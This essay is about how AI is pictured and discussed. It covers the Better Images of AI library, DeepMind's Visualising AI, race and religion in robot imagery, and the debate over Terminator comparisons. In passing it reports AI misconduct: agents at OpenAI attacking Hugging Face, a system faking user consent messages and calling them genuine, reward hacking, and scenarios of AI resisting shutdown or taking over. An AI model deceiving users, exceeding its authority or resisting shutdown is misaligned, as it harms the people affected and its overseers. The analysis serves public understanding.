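That attempt began with a free picture library, also called Better Images of AI, which opened on 14 December 2021 (Price, 2021, in *New Resource*). We and AI, founded by Tania Duarte, manages the project, and the BBC's research department helped with pictures and the website. In 2022 one of Britain's public research councils paid for a year-long study led by Kanta Dihal at Cambridge. UKRI's *Better Images of AI*, the funder's record of the study, describes four online roundtables, where people who use such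 pictures explained what they needed, and four workshops, where they tried out the 26 pictures the library then had. More than 100 people took part, including journalists, artists, academics and people from AI companies. The guide came out in January 2023.

### What the guide advises

Dihal and Duarte give a reason for each thing they want editors to avoid. A picture of a brain suggests that a machine can do anything a brain can. Falling code reminds some viewers of the Matrix films, in which machines enslave people, and everyone else sees a wall of symbols. Blue can seem masculine, clinical and distant. A machine that looks human seems to act of its own free will, which hides the people who made it. They also warn against science fiction references, white robots, white men in suits, and copies of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, in which God's finger almost touches Adam's.

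Image reformers recommend honesty, humanity, necessity and specificity in pictures of AI. For an article about software that reads X-rays, an honest picture would not show a humanoid robot with a stethoscope, because no such machine exists. Humanity means showing people who make or use the software, and specificity means showing an X-ray rather than a general symbol for AI. Necessity means asking whether an article needs a picture of AI at all, since an article about AI on farms, for example, can show a farm.

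The advice on necessity is probably the most useful, because any editor can follow it by using an ordinary photograph. Honesty, which Dihal and Duarte explain as showing what a system can do now without extrapolating into an unlikely future, is harder to apply. A picture of hundreds of programs working together to break into a company would have failed that test in 2023, but such a break-in happened in 2026. A rule against showing what machines can't yet do will exclude some accurate warnings along with the silly ones. The guide also quotes a journalism professor who said that "the human is always in the loop", which was not true of the attack on Hugging Face.

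### Three pictures from the library

Some of the library's best-known pictures came from AI4Media, an EU-funded research consortium that commissioned artists and held an open call. The 14 resulting pictures are about human labour, power and the use of natural resources. AIxDESIGN's *Better Images of Responsible AI* (2023) says the work took place between September 2023 and January 2024.

*Data is a Mirror of Us*, by Anne Fehres and Luke Conroy, is a collage of mirrors that reflect many different people. It illustrates that AI systems learn from records of what people have done. This helps explain biased decisions, such as those of the program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

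In *Braided Networks 1*, a photograph by Jazmin Morris, a young brown woman with cornrows wears a sculpture made of braided hair. Its balls and rods are arranged like a diagram of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Morris wanted the hours of work that go into such a hairstyle to represent the unseen work behind AI, much of it done by women of colour. The idea is clever, but readers who have never seen a network diagram will need the caption.

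Clarote's *Power/Profit* is a crowded drawing that viewers can turn any way up. Men in suits sit round a table, someone works in a data centre, other people stand on a production line, and enormous hands control the scenes. It shows ownership well and comes closer than most pictures to showing structural risk. But the hands suggest that somebody is in charge of it all, and nobody was in the case of the three insurers that dropped their checks.

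### Race, gender and religion

Some objections to robot pictures apply even when the robot looks friendly. Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argued that people picture intelligent machines as white in colour, ethnicity or both. The top results of their Google image search for "artificial intelligence" included two pictures of real human hands and two of humanoid robots, all of them white. That is a tiny sample, but a search for "artificial intelligence robot" produced many more examples.

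People may see a white robot as white only in colour, like a white kettle, and not as racially white. Cave and Dihal answer this objection with an experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, who coloured pictures of a robot to match the skin of white or Black people. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants said that the robot belonged to the matching race. The experiment shows that people can see race in a robot, but not that they see it in plain white plastic.

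Cave and Dihal think that white designers treating white as the default can't be the whole explanation, because white writers have often given aliens the features of other races, as with the villain Ming in *Flash Gordon*. They suggest that white audiences associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and so can't imagine anyone else overtaking them. They also suspect that the imagery reflects a fantasy of leisure in which white machines replace servants of colour. They say these interpretations need more research.

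One harm Cave and Dihal suggest is that depicting AI as white may skew which AI failures people worry about. If people imagine AI as a white professional, they may worry mainly about the jobs of white professionals, when poorer and marginalised people are likely to suffer more. Giving the robots darker skin would not be a simple remedy. In a study that Cave and Dihal cite, Strait and colleagues compared online comments on videos of three female androids. The Black and Asian androids each received more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the white one.

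Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected to Cave and Dihal that AI is essentially the automation of mathematics and logic. That may be true of the software, but they were writing about how people portray it. Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, was more sympathetic and wanted researchers to study gender together with whiteness. Gender may affect what danger viewers expect. For example, Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator overpowers people, while Ava in *Ex Machina* seduces a man into helping her.

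Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, has written about the "AI Creation Meme", her name for pictures in which a robot's hand and a human hand almost touch, like God's and Adam's in Michelangelo's fresco. She told FARSIGHT that the meme brings a lot of baggage. According to the university's *Digital Religions*, she has found that even atheists often use religious images when they talk about AI. Singler collected 79 versions of the meme. The machine was in Adam's place in 53 of them and in God's place in 26, though she thinks designers chose the sides for how they looked. Almost all the human hands were white and male. One version illustrated the European Commission's page about its group of AI experts, and another was on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which had complained about pictures of evil robots.

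Dihal and Duarte say this picture makes AI seem mystical and its developers divine. It also gives a poor idea of how AI fails, because it suggests that AI comes to life in an instant, as Skynet does. At OpenAI, by contrast, the habits behind the attack on Hugging Face grew gradually during training, when people could still have corrected them.

### A developer commissions its own portrait

Google DeepMind has a larger collection, Visualising AI. It was under way by June 2022, when Visuelle's *Visualising AI* (2022) listed ethics and safety among its themes. According to Google Design's *Artistic Intelligence*, 13 artists made more than 100 pictures and animations, which anyone may use for free. Google DeepMind's *Visualising AI* explains that the artists first talked to the company's researchers, engineers and ethicists.

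The obvious criticism is that Google DeepMind, which develops AI, was choosing how its own technology would be pictured. It picked the artists and the topics, which included energy efficiency, biodiversity and creative collaboration, and supplied many of the experts. Its head of communications and marketing speaks for the project on the company's page. A feature about the project in the design magazine It's Nice That complained that cold, dystopian pictures add to scepticism about AI. A company that wants people to accept its products has good reason to replace such pictures with prettier ones.

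This doesn't make the pictures false, and some are less flattering than one might expect. Ariel Lu's are about data labelling, the undervalued work of preparing examples for AI to learn from. The Better Images library includes some of DeepMind's pictures, so the reformers evidently don't think the source makes them unsuitable. A DeepMind grant also partly funded Dihal's work on whiteness.

ZDNET's *Why DeepMind's AI visualization is utterly useless* complained instead that the pictures don't explain anything. To illustrate image generators, Linus Zoll showed a snowy landscape with a tree, and beside it the same scene built of grey and silver cubes. The picture is attractive, but few people would learn from it how a program makes pictures. However, ZDNET was judging the collection as diagrams, and most pictures above news articles don't explain anything either.

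A newer project teaches people to make their own pictures of AI from archival material. Smith (2025), in *Playbook released with guidance on creating images of AI*, describes the project's 38-page handbook, which AIxDESIGN, a community of designers, produced with the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision. The handbook could increase the supply of such pictures, but only for people with time to make a collage.

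### Why the old pictures survive

Most stock pictures come from freelancers who sell them for small sums through libraries such as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock. These freelancers make what already sells and tag it with the words buyers search for. An editor on a deadline searches for "artificial intelligence", sees pictures of robots and buys one, and the next freelancer makes a similar one. Many news organisations also have contracts with these libraries, which makes it easier to keep using them.

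Search engines reinforce the pattern. Google's image search tends to favour stock libraries and large news sites, which already carry robot images, and to keep popular pictures near the top. The philosopher Alberto Romele and his co-author Marta Severo describe a loop in which algorithms increasingly determine how AI is pictured.

Image generators reinforce the cycle because they learned from the same pictures. When the Reuters Institute's interviewer asked ChatGPT for an image of recent developments in AI, it produced a futuristic city full of robots and blue screens. People can sell generated pictures through stock libraries, and later generators may learn from those pictures. Duarte told Wodecki that video makers had used generators to invent a robot character for Google's Gemini, and that even professionals mistook it for an official one.

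The continued use of robot pictures is a structural problem, like the insurers' missing checks. Everyone involved makes a reasonable choice, and one editor who refuses to use the pictures changes very little.

### Who uses the alternatives

According to UKRI's record, the reformers' well-known users include Time, The Independent and The Washington Post. BBC journalists and editors use the guide, the record adds, and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, replaced a humanlike picture of AI after reading it. Scottish AI Playbook's *Better images of AI* recommends the library, and Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* suggests searching for terms related to the rest of one's work instead of for AI. These are signs of real interest, but none is a newsroom rule against robot pictures.

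The usage figure is less impressive than it looks. The record gives an estimate of 261,000 uses, which is the number of results Google News gave for "better images of AI" in March 2024. Such totals are rough, and this one appears in the record both for the whole library and for the 30 pictures added in November 2023. The record also lists a DeepMind picture project among the effects of the guide, but if that means Visualising AI, it began before the guide existed. The information in the record came from staff of the project it describes, who had a reason to present their work favourably.

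Google DeepMind reports more than 100 million views and 850,000 downloads of its pictures, but a download doesn't show whether the picture appeared with a news article. Robots became a smaller share of German newspaper pictures between 2019 and 2023, though ChatGPT's arrival is a more likely cause than a library of a few dozen images.

The library's small size is a serious limitation. It had 36 pictures by early 2023, while six German publications printed 668 with their AI stories in one year. Maggie Mustaklem, who recommends the library, found nothing in it that suited a client in health care. Her interview with the Reuters Institute and Wodecki's article both open with the same picture, *Data is a Mirror of Us*. If many more editors had used the library, that picture might have become a cliché too.

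Better pictures also don't guarantee better articles. The Independent's article about an "AI revolt" had one from the library.

### Can a picture show a wrong goal?

The new pictures show labour, data and ownership well, but none of those described here shows a system pursuing a wrong goal or deceiving its makers. Dihal and Duarte's list of pictures that participants said were missing includes ones for children and ones of facial recognition, but none of this kind of failure. Visualising AI's safety theme may have produced a picture that shows it.

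The closest example comes from another Google project. *Google Asks Artists To Defy Visual Cliches Of AI, With Striking Results* describes a photograph by Max Pinckers of delivery couriers whom an automated system has sent to the same place. The photograph shows an AI failure without including a robot, but viewers can't tell from it whether the system was pursuing the wrong goal or had made a mistake.

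A wrong goal is hard to photograph because the viewer has to compare what people wanted with what the machine did. In a discussion published by AIhub (2022), the roboticist Oskar von Stryk said he liked short cartoons of two or three panels with a little conversation. That format would suit the problem, since the first panel could show a manager asking for shorter waiting lists and the second a program deleting patients from them. To illustrate deception, an editor could print an agent's private notes beside the report it gave its makers. The shoggoth in its smiling mask conveys deception faster, but it comes from a horror story and breaks most of the guide's rules.

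Romele thinks accuracy is the wrong standard, because "AI" covers so many machines, businesses and hopes that no single picture could represent it accurately. He objects to the usual pictures because people can look at thousands of them without thinking critically about AI. He borrows the philosopher Jacques Rancière's idea that politics depends on disagreement, and wants "pensive" pictures that have several possible meanings and start arguments. *Power/Profit* is probably close to what he has in mind.

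He is right that an accurate picture can be useless, since a photograph of a server rack tells most people nothing. But an argument that starts from a false picture can waste time, as when people debate whether chatbots hate us. People can also disagree about an accurate picture. A still from the boat-racing game that OpenAI compared with the attack on Hugging Face would be accurate and specific, and readers could argue about whether the program going round in circles had cheated or its makers had rewarded the wrong thing.

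## Should people who warn about AI invoke the Terminator?

People who warn about AI can ask editors not to illustrate their articles with robots, but audiences may think of robots anyway, and sooner or later somebody asks whether the warning is about something like *The Terminator*. Many of the best-known people giving these warnings have said no, while a few writers think the honest answer is yes. The dispute matters to the claim that killer-robot imagery leads to worse decisions, because officials who laugh at a warning are unlikely to act on it.

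### The case for saying no

In March 2021, on the podcast *The Weeds*, host Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked Kelsey Piper, who wrote about AI for Vox, whether the danger was real. Piper replied, as skluug quotes her, that the danger did not look much like the film and that science fiction had damaged work on the subject. Listeners imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come after us with guns, she said, so of course they find the idea ridiculous. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison, presumably because it kept selling a product it knew to be dangerous.

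Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the malice that the Terminator image attributes to machines. On Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, Harris called the fear that machines will spontaneously turn malicious a cartoon. Yudkowsky said that people on every side were tired of journalists who put a Terminator on each article. He added that nobody sensible thinks computer chips will defy the laws of physics to start wishing people harm, and that if a machine did something terrible, an ordinary chain of causes would have led to it.

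Stuart Russell, who worked on the model of the robot and its off switch, made a similar point about consciousness in a 2014 discussion on the website Edge. He thought people should worry about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, because the objective behind those decisions might not match ours. He later helped make the film *Slaughterbots*, so he doesn't object to films as such.

Stuart Armstrong was the bluntest, writing in *[LINK] AI risk summary published in “The Conversation* that the real risks "in no way resemble" the popular image of the Terminator, which lacks extreme intelligence. His book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) opens with a story that makes the same point. Skynet sends a Terminator to destroy a rival AI, a program on a small laptop in a university IT department. The Terminator machine-guns the place. The program can't move or shoot, so it offers to help Skynet if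 the Terminator spares it.

Piper and Armstrong both rejected the Terminator comparison. Piper feared that it made the danger sound absurd, while Armstrong thought it made the danger sound too small, as though a well-armed person could deal with it.

### The case for saying yes

The blogger skluug disliked Piper's answer and in 2022 published a different one, roughly that the time travel is made up and the rest might really happen. The argument is that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves, and that this AI may not share their goals. According to skluug, these two premises make rogue AI both a believable story and a real concern. Someone who asks whether the danger is like *The Terminator* is asking whether machines might exterminate us, not about cyborgs from the future. The objection that Skynet hates people also fails, because in the first two films it acts to protect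 itself.

The two premises do not imply extermination, though, because the machine would also need a goal that people obstruct and the means to remove them. Skluug treats these conditions as a detail that a short summary can leave out, but for a sceptic such as LeCun they are most of what needs proving.

The argument's next step is that denying the likeness is dishonest. As skluug reconstructs it, people who refuse the comparison reason that listeners find the film silly, that they don't want listeners to find AI risk silly, and that they should therefore say the two are different. That would be harmless if they meant only Schwarzenegger's one-liners. But they usually also mean the film's account of why a machine might turn on people, and they say this for its effect, not because it is true. The blogger accuses them of motivated reasoning, not deliberate lying. The charge is still unfair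 to Armstrong, whose reason for refusing the comparison is a true statement about the film.

Denying the resemblance can also confuse people. A civil servant might hear that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, and then that a military system might come to see its operators as an obstacle, resist being switched off and kill everyone. She will wonder whether she has misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. According to skluug, reassuring her about the film can't help anyway, because people find it silly largely for suggesting that a machine could wipe out humanity, an idea the speaker shares.

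Yglesias agreed with skluug. In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, he wrote that the relevant part of the films happens off screen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. Someone who saw them once, 20 years ago, remembers an android in a leather jacket with a shotgun, so a speaker who accepts the comparison has to explain which part she means. In his sample conversation, a researcher accepts it with "Basically!" and immediately adds that nobody is worried about androids wandering the streets.

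Yglesias also thought the films were right about politics. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that will lead to Skynet, but in the third film she turns out to have only delayed the war. He found this realistic because rival armed forces will continue such research whatever happens to one laboratory.

Yglesias's weakest argument was that researchers who see danger in AI should embrace the films because researchers who see none complain about them. Zador and LeCun complain because they think viewers learn something false from them, and a false belief can make people fear the wrong thing. Yglesias admitted that he wasn't sure mass communication about AI mattered at all.

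Supporters of the comparison have an encouraging precedent. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, described how a comet hit Jupiter in the 1990s and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed a few years later, around the time work on asteroid defence gained lasting support from both American parties. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. The asteroid films also gave viewers a roughly accurate idea of the danger.

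### How a denial misled readers

Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." was about Christiano's two scenarios, and skluug found two mistakes in it. Matthews wrote that the people in the film built Skynet to slaughter people, but they built it for defence. He also misunderstood the "bang" scenario, in which systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis. Matthews took influence to mean persuasion, so he described a broken society in which machines go on giving people advice.

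Christiano corrected this in reply to a reader. By "influence" he meant control of resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. He said that this half of his forecast "really is more like Terminator" and that the article was more accurate about the other half, the slow whimper. He accepted some of the blame for choosing a vague word. He couldn't tell whether Matthews had based his theme on a misreading of the scenario or misread it to fit the theme.

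In the second case, the wish to say that AI risk is unlike the film would have removed the armies from a forecast that included them. Someone who was evidently Matthews commented under skluug's essay, admitting that he had not seen the film for a while and promising to be clearer about influence. One article can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a writer can reject a film's picture of AI and still describe AI incorrectly.

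### Who is listening

Critics of skluug's essay replied that the right answer depends on the audience. Engineers and officials are busy, many are already sceptical, and they may decide within seconds whether to listen to a speaker. If she mentions Skynet, they may suspect that her worries come from films. The real dangers resemble *The Terminator* in some ways and differ in others, so a speaker can stress the differences without saying anything false.

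These replies persuaded skluug to withdraw part of the argument. The blogger wrote that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of judgement and a first conversation leaves no room for a full account. But skluug still favoured the comparison for the wider public, whose support a government would need before spending heavily on AI safety. Some experts may also avoid the field because it sounds strange to their friends and families. It is easier for a researcher to mention a film at a party than to explain instrumental convergence to everyone she meets.

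Other critics pointed out that the comparison makes people picture a metal soldier treading on skulls, which suggests that the danger is in the robots and that people could fight back. In reply, skluug said that any one route to disaster is unlikely, and that robots are at least easy to picture. That reply seems too relaxed, because somebody who thinks the danger is in the robots may see no reason to worry about a program on a laptop, as Armstrong argued.

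One researcher who had often explained AI risk reported that listeners who thought of the Terminator didn't find the risk any less plausible, and that the film made it feel more real to them. He had repeated the claim that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, until he watched *Terminator 2* and felt embarrassed. His report is only an impression of his own audiences.

No one seems to have properly tested the two answers. The closest test is an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, in which pictures of film villains, including a Terminator, made no significant difference by themselves to Americans' support for AI. This is weak evidence that mentioning the film neither gains nor loses much support among the general public, but it is no guide to officials, who might react quite differently. A simple test would be to send legislators' staff one of three versions of a short briefing, one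 comparing the danger to Skynet, one denying the likeness and one mentioning no film, and compare how many agree to a meeting.

In America, officials may be harder to win over than the public. Golding's *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses* reported University of Maryland surveys in which 80 per cent of respondents, and 79 per cent of Republicans, supported a federal agency to oversee new AI programs. At about the same time, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required safeguards against catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

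Another poll found that 64 per cent thought advanced AI would probably threaten humanity's survival eventually. Franzen (2026) warned in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that the polling firm leans Democratic and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions. But if these figures are even roughly right, the public doesn't need a film to take the danger seriously.

### The films as a way to dismiss warnings

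On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of that within ten years at over 10 per cent. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

Opponents of regulation and sceptics soon brought up the Terminator. Steven Greenhut's column for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, was titled *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). He described a British report that documents 1,664 cases in 2026 of AI systems slipping out of control, and said it read like the scene before Skynet becomes self-aware. In one case, a system inserted fake messages from its user to simulate consent, then told the user they were genuine.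 Greenhut replied only that every technology has good and bad sides. He argued instead that legislators who can't fix the computer system at the Department of Motor Vehicles won't be able to control AI. That is a reasonable worry, but it would apply just as well if every incident were as serious as the report's compilers think.

Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, told CNBC that AI's risks were "more banal" than Terminator and Skynet scenarios. According to Asianet Newsable's *RDDT Co-Founder Wants To Cut Through AI Noise*, he wanted people to discuss swarms of agents instead. Amodei's essay was largely about the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. So Ohanian used Skynet to make the warnings sound exaggerated, then recommended discussing one of their main subjects.

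Two of the academics Golding interviewed rejected a Terminator-style ending on more technical grounds. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said that current models only react to instructions, and that the agents at OpenAI had attacked weaknesses because somebody asked them to. But OpenAI had asked them to attack test programs, not another company. Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University said that the way to avoid Skynet is not to give a system control of anything dangerous. That advice, which he took from the film, is good, but it depends on people remembering to follow it. Hammond himself described a shopping program that spent far too much because its developers had forgotten to set a limit.

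Some sceptics relied on the same false ideas as the films without naming a film. Saltiel, in *AI*, argued that AI can't yet seize control of events in the real world, and cited a Chinese robot that beat Usain Bolt's sprint record and then fell over. That example is relevant only if a dangerous AI needs a robot body. VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article with a picture of a robot staring at knives, made with ChatGPT. Franzen argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He was more worried about people using AI to hurt one another.

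Vice President JD Vance invoked Frankenstein instead. At an AI summit in Los Angeles he told companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", and said they should not ask the government for regulation, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so Vance was taking the danger more seriously than Trump did. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, saw this half-sceptical stance as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. Vance accepted the monster story but did not support the policy that people who warn about AI wanted. He left each company responsible for stopping, but a company that stopped alone would fall behind the others, which is why Amodei had asked for coordination.

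Coxon and Amodei probably could not have avoided these replies by refusing the comparison. Coxon accepted it in his interview with CBS News, but Amodei described the Hugging Face attack without mentioning Skynet, and sceptics brought it up anyway.

### What researchers said after the summer

A dramatic warning about AI can mislead without mentioning the Terminator. As quoted in NDTV's *Negative Forces*, Amodei wrote that the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. But hundreds of the agents never joined the attack, and some sacrificed only runs that they thought were lost anyway. In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) objected to this sort of telling. He called anxiety about AI rational but thought the public conversation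 that month had been "absurd and irresponsible".

Press coverage that month also supported skluug's point about confusion. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, said the debate was about misuse and loss of control, not situations like those in the *Terminator* films. It then described loss of control as highly intelligent agents that copy and improve themselves and start pursuing their own goals. A reader who knows the films would reasonably ask how that differs from Skynet.

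Coxon agreed with skluug on honesty. According to Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, he wrote that many executives and leading researchers choose their public words to sound reasonable, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. We have only his account of the private conversations. But he was giving up his job and suggesting that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the view in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) that the AI industry has itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity.

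Coxon was willing to mention the film, but a week after resigning he admitted that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone and said he needed to work on it, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*. *The Terminator* could not have helped him much, because it depicts a motive and a war but doesn't believably explain how a program would defeat us.

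Several researchers changed their minds that summer about the speed of AI development, but not about the Terminator comparison. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) ran the news under a joke about reaching for the Skynet. NDTV's *Reddit Co-Founder Criticises Industry For 'Tone Deaf' Explanation About AI Risks* reported that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR because he thought the stakes had become too high. None of the four people who had rejected the comparison seems to have reconsidered, so the clearest changes of mind about it are still the small ones skluug and Matthews made in 2022.

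### Which disagreements are about facts

Piper and skluug disagree more about how to talk to people than about machines. The table separates the questions that evidence could settle from the one it couldn't.

| Question | Kind | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| Would a dangerous AI have to hate people? | Fact | Yudkowsky, skluug and Yglesias all say no |
| Does Skynet hate people? | Fact about the films | Piper's and Harris's remarks imply that it does; the first two films support skluug |
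| Would the danger come from humanoid robots? | Fact | Armstrong rejects the idea, and skluug thinks it particularly unlikely |
| Could AI kill everyone in the next decade or so? | Fact | Coxon and Hubinger take it seriously; Misra, Hammond and Franzen think it very unlikely |
| Does mentioning the film put officials off? | Fact | Untested |
| Should a speaker risk ridicule to give the plainest answer? | Tactics and values | Yes, according to skluug; Piper wanted to avoid it |

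The disagreement over whether AI could kill everyone is by far the most important, and neither answer to the Terminator question helps to settle it. Someone who agrees with Misra will find the film misleading even if a speaker carefully separates Skynet from the androids. People who already fear a takeover disagree mainly about the last two rows. They could settle one of these by experiment, but the other depends on how much they value plain speaking and whether they are talking to a senator or a stranger at a party.

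Yglesias's answer, with a small correction, would work for either. A speaker could say that the part of The Terminator where people try to switch the computer off and it fights back is a real concern, but the robots and the long war are not. This takes about ten seconds to say, contains nothing false, and leaves the listener wondering whether an AI would resist being switched off, which is a better question than whether androids are coming.

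Since the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, speakers have also had a real event to talk about. In Ord's example, the comet hit Jupiter before the asteroid films came out, so politicians had something to worry about besides fiction. The Hugging Face attack might give them a similar reason to worry about AI, and so might smaller attacks. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* reports that later in 2026, after an apparently AI-aided attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI was at a point where it could tip into causing significant harm. He could use that attack, rather than a film, to explain what he meant.
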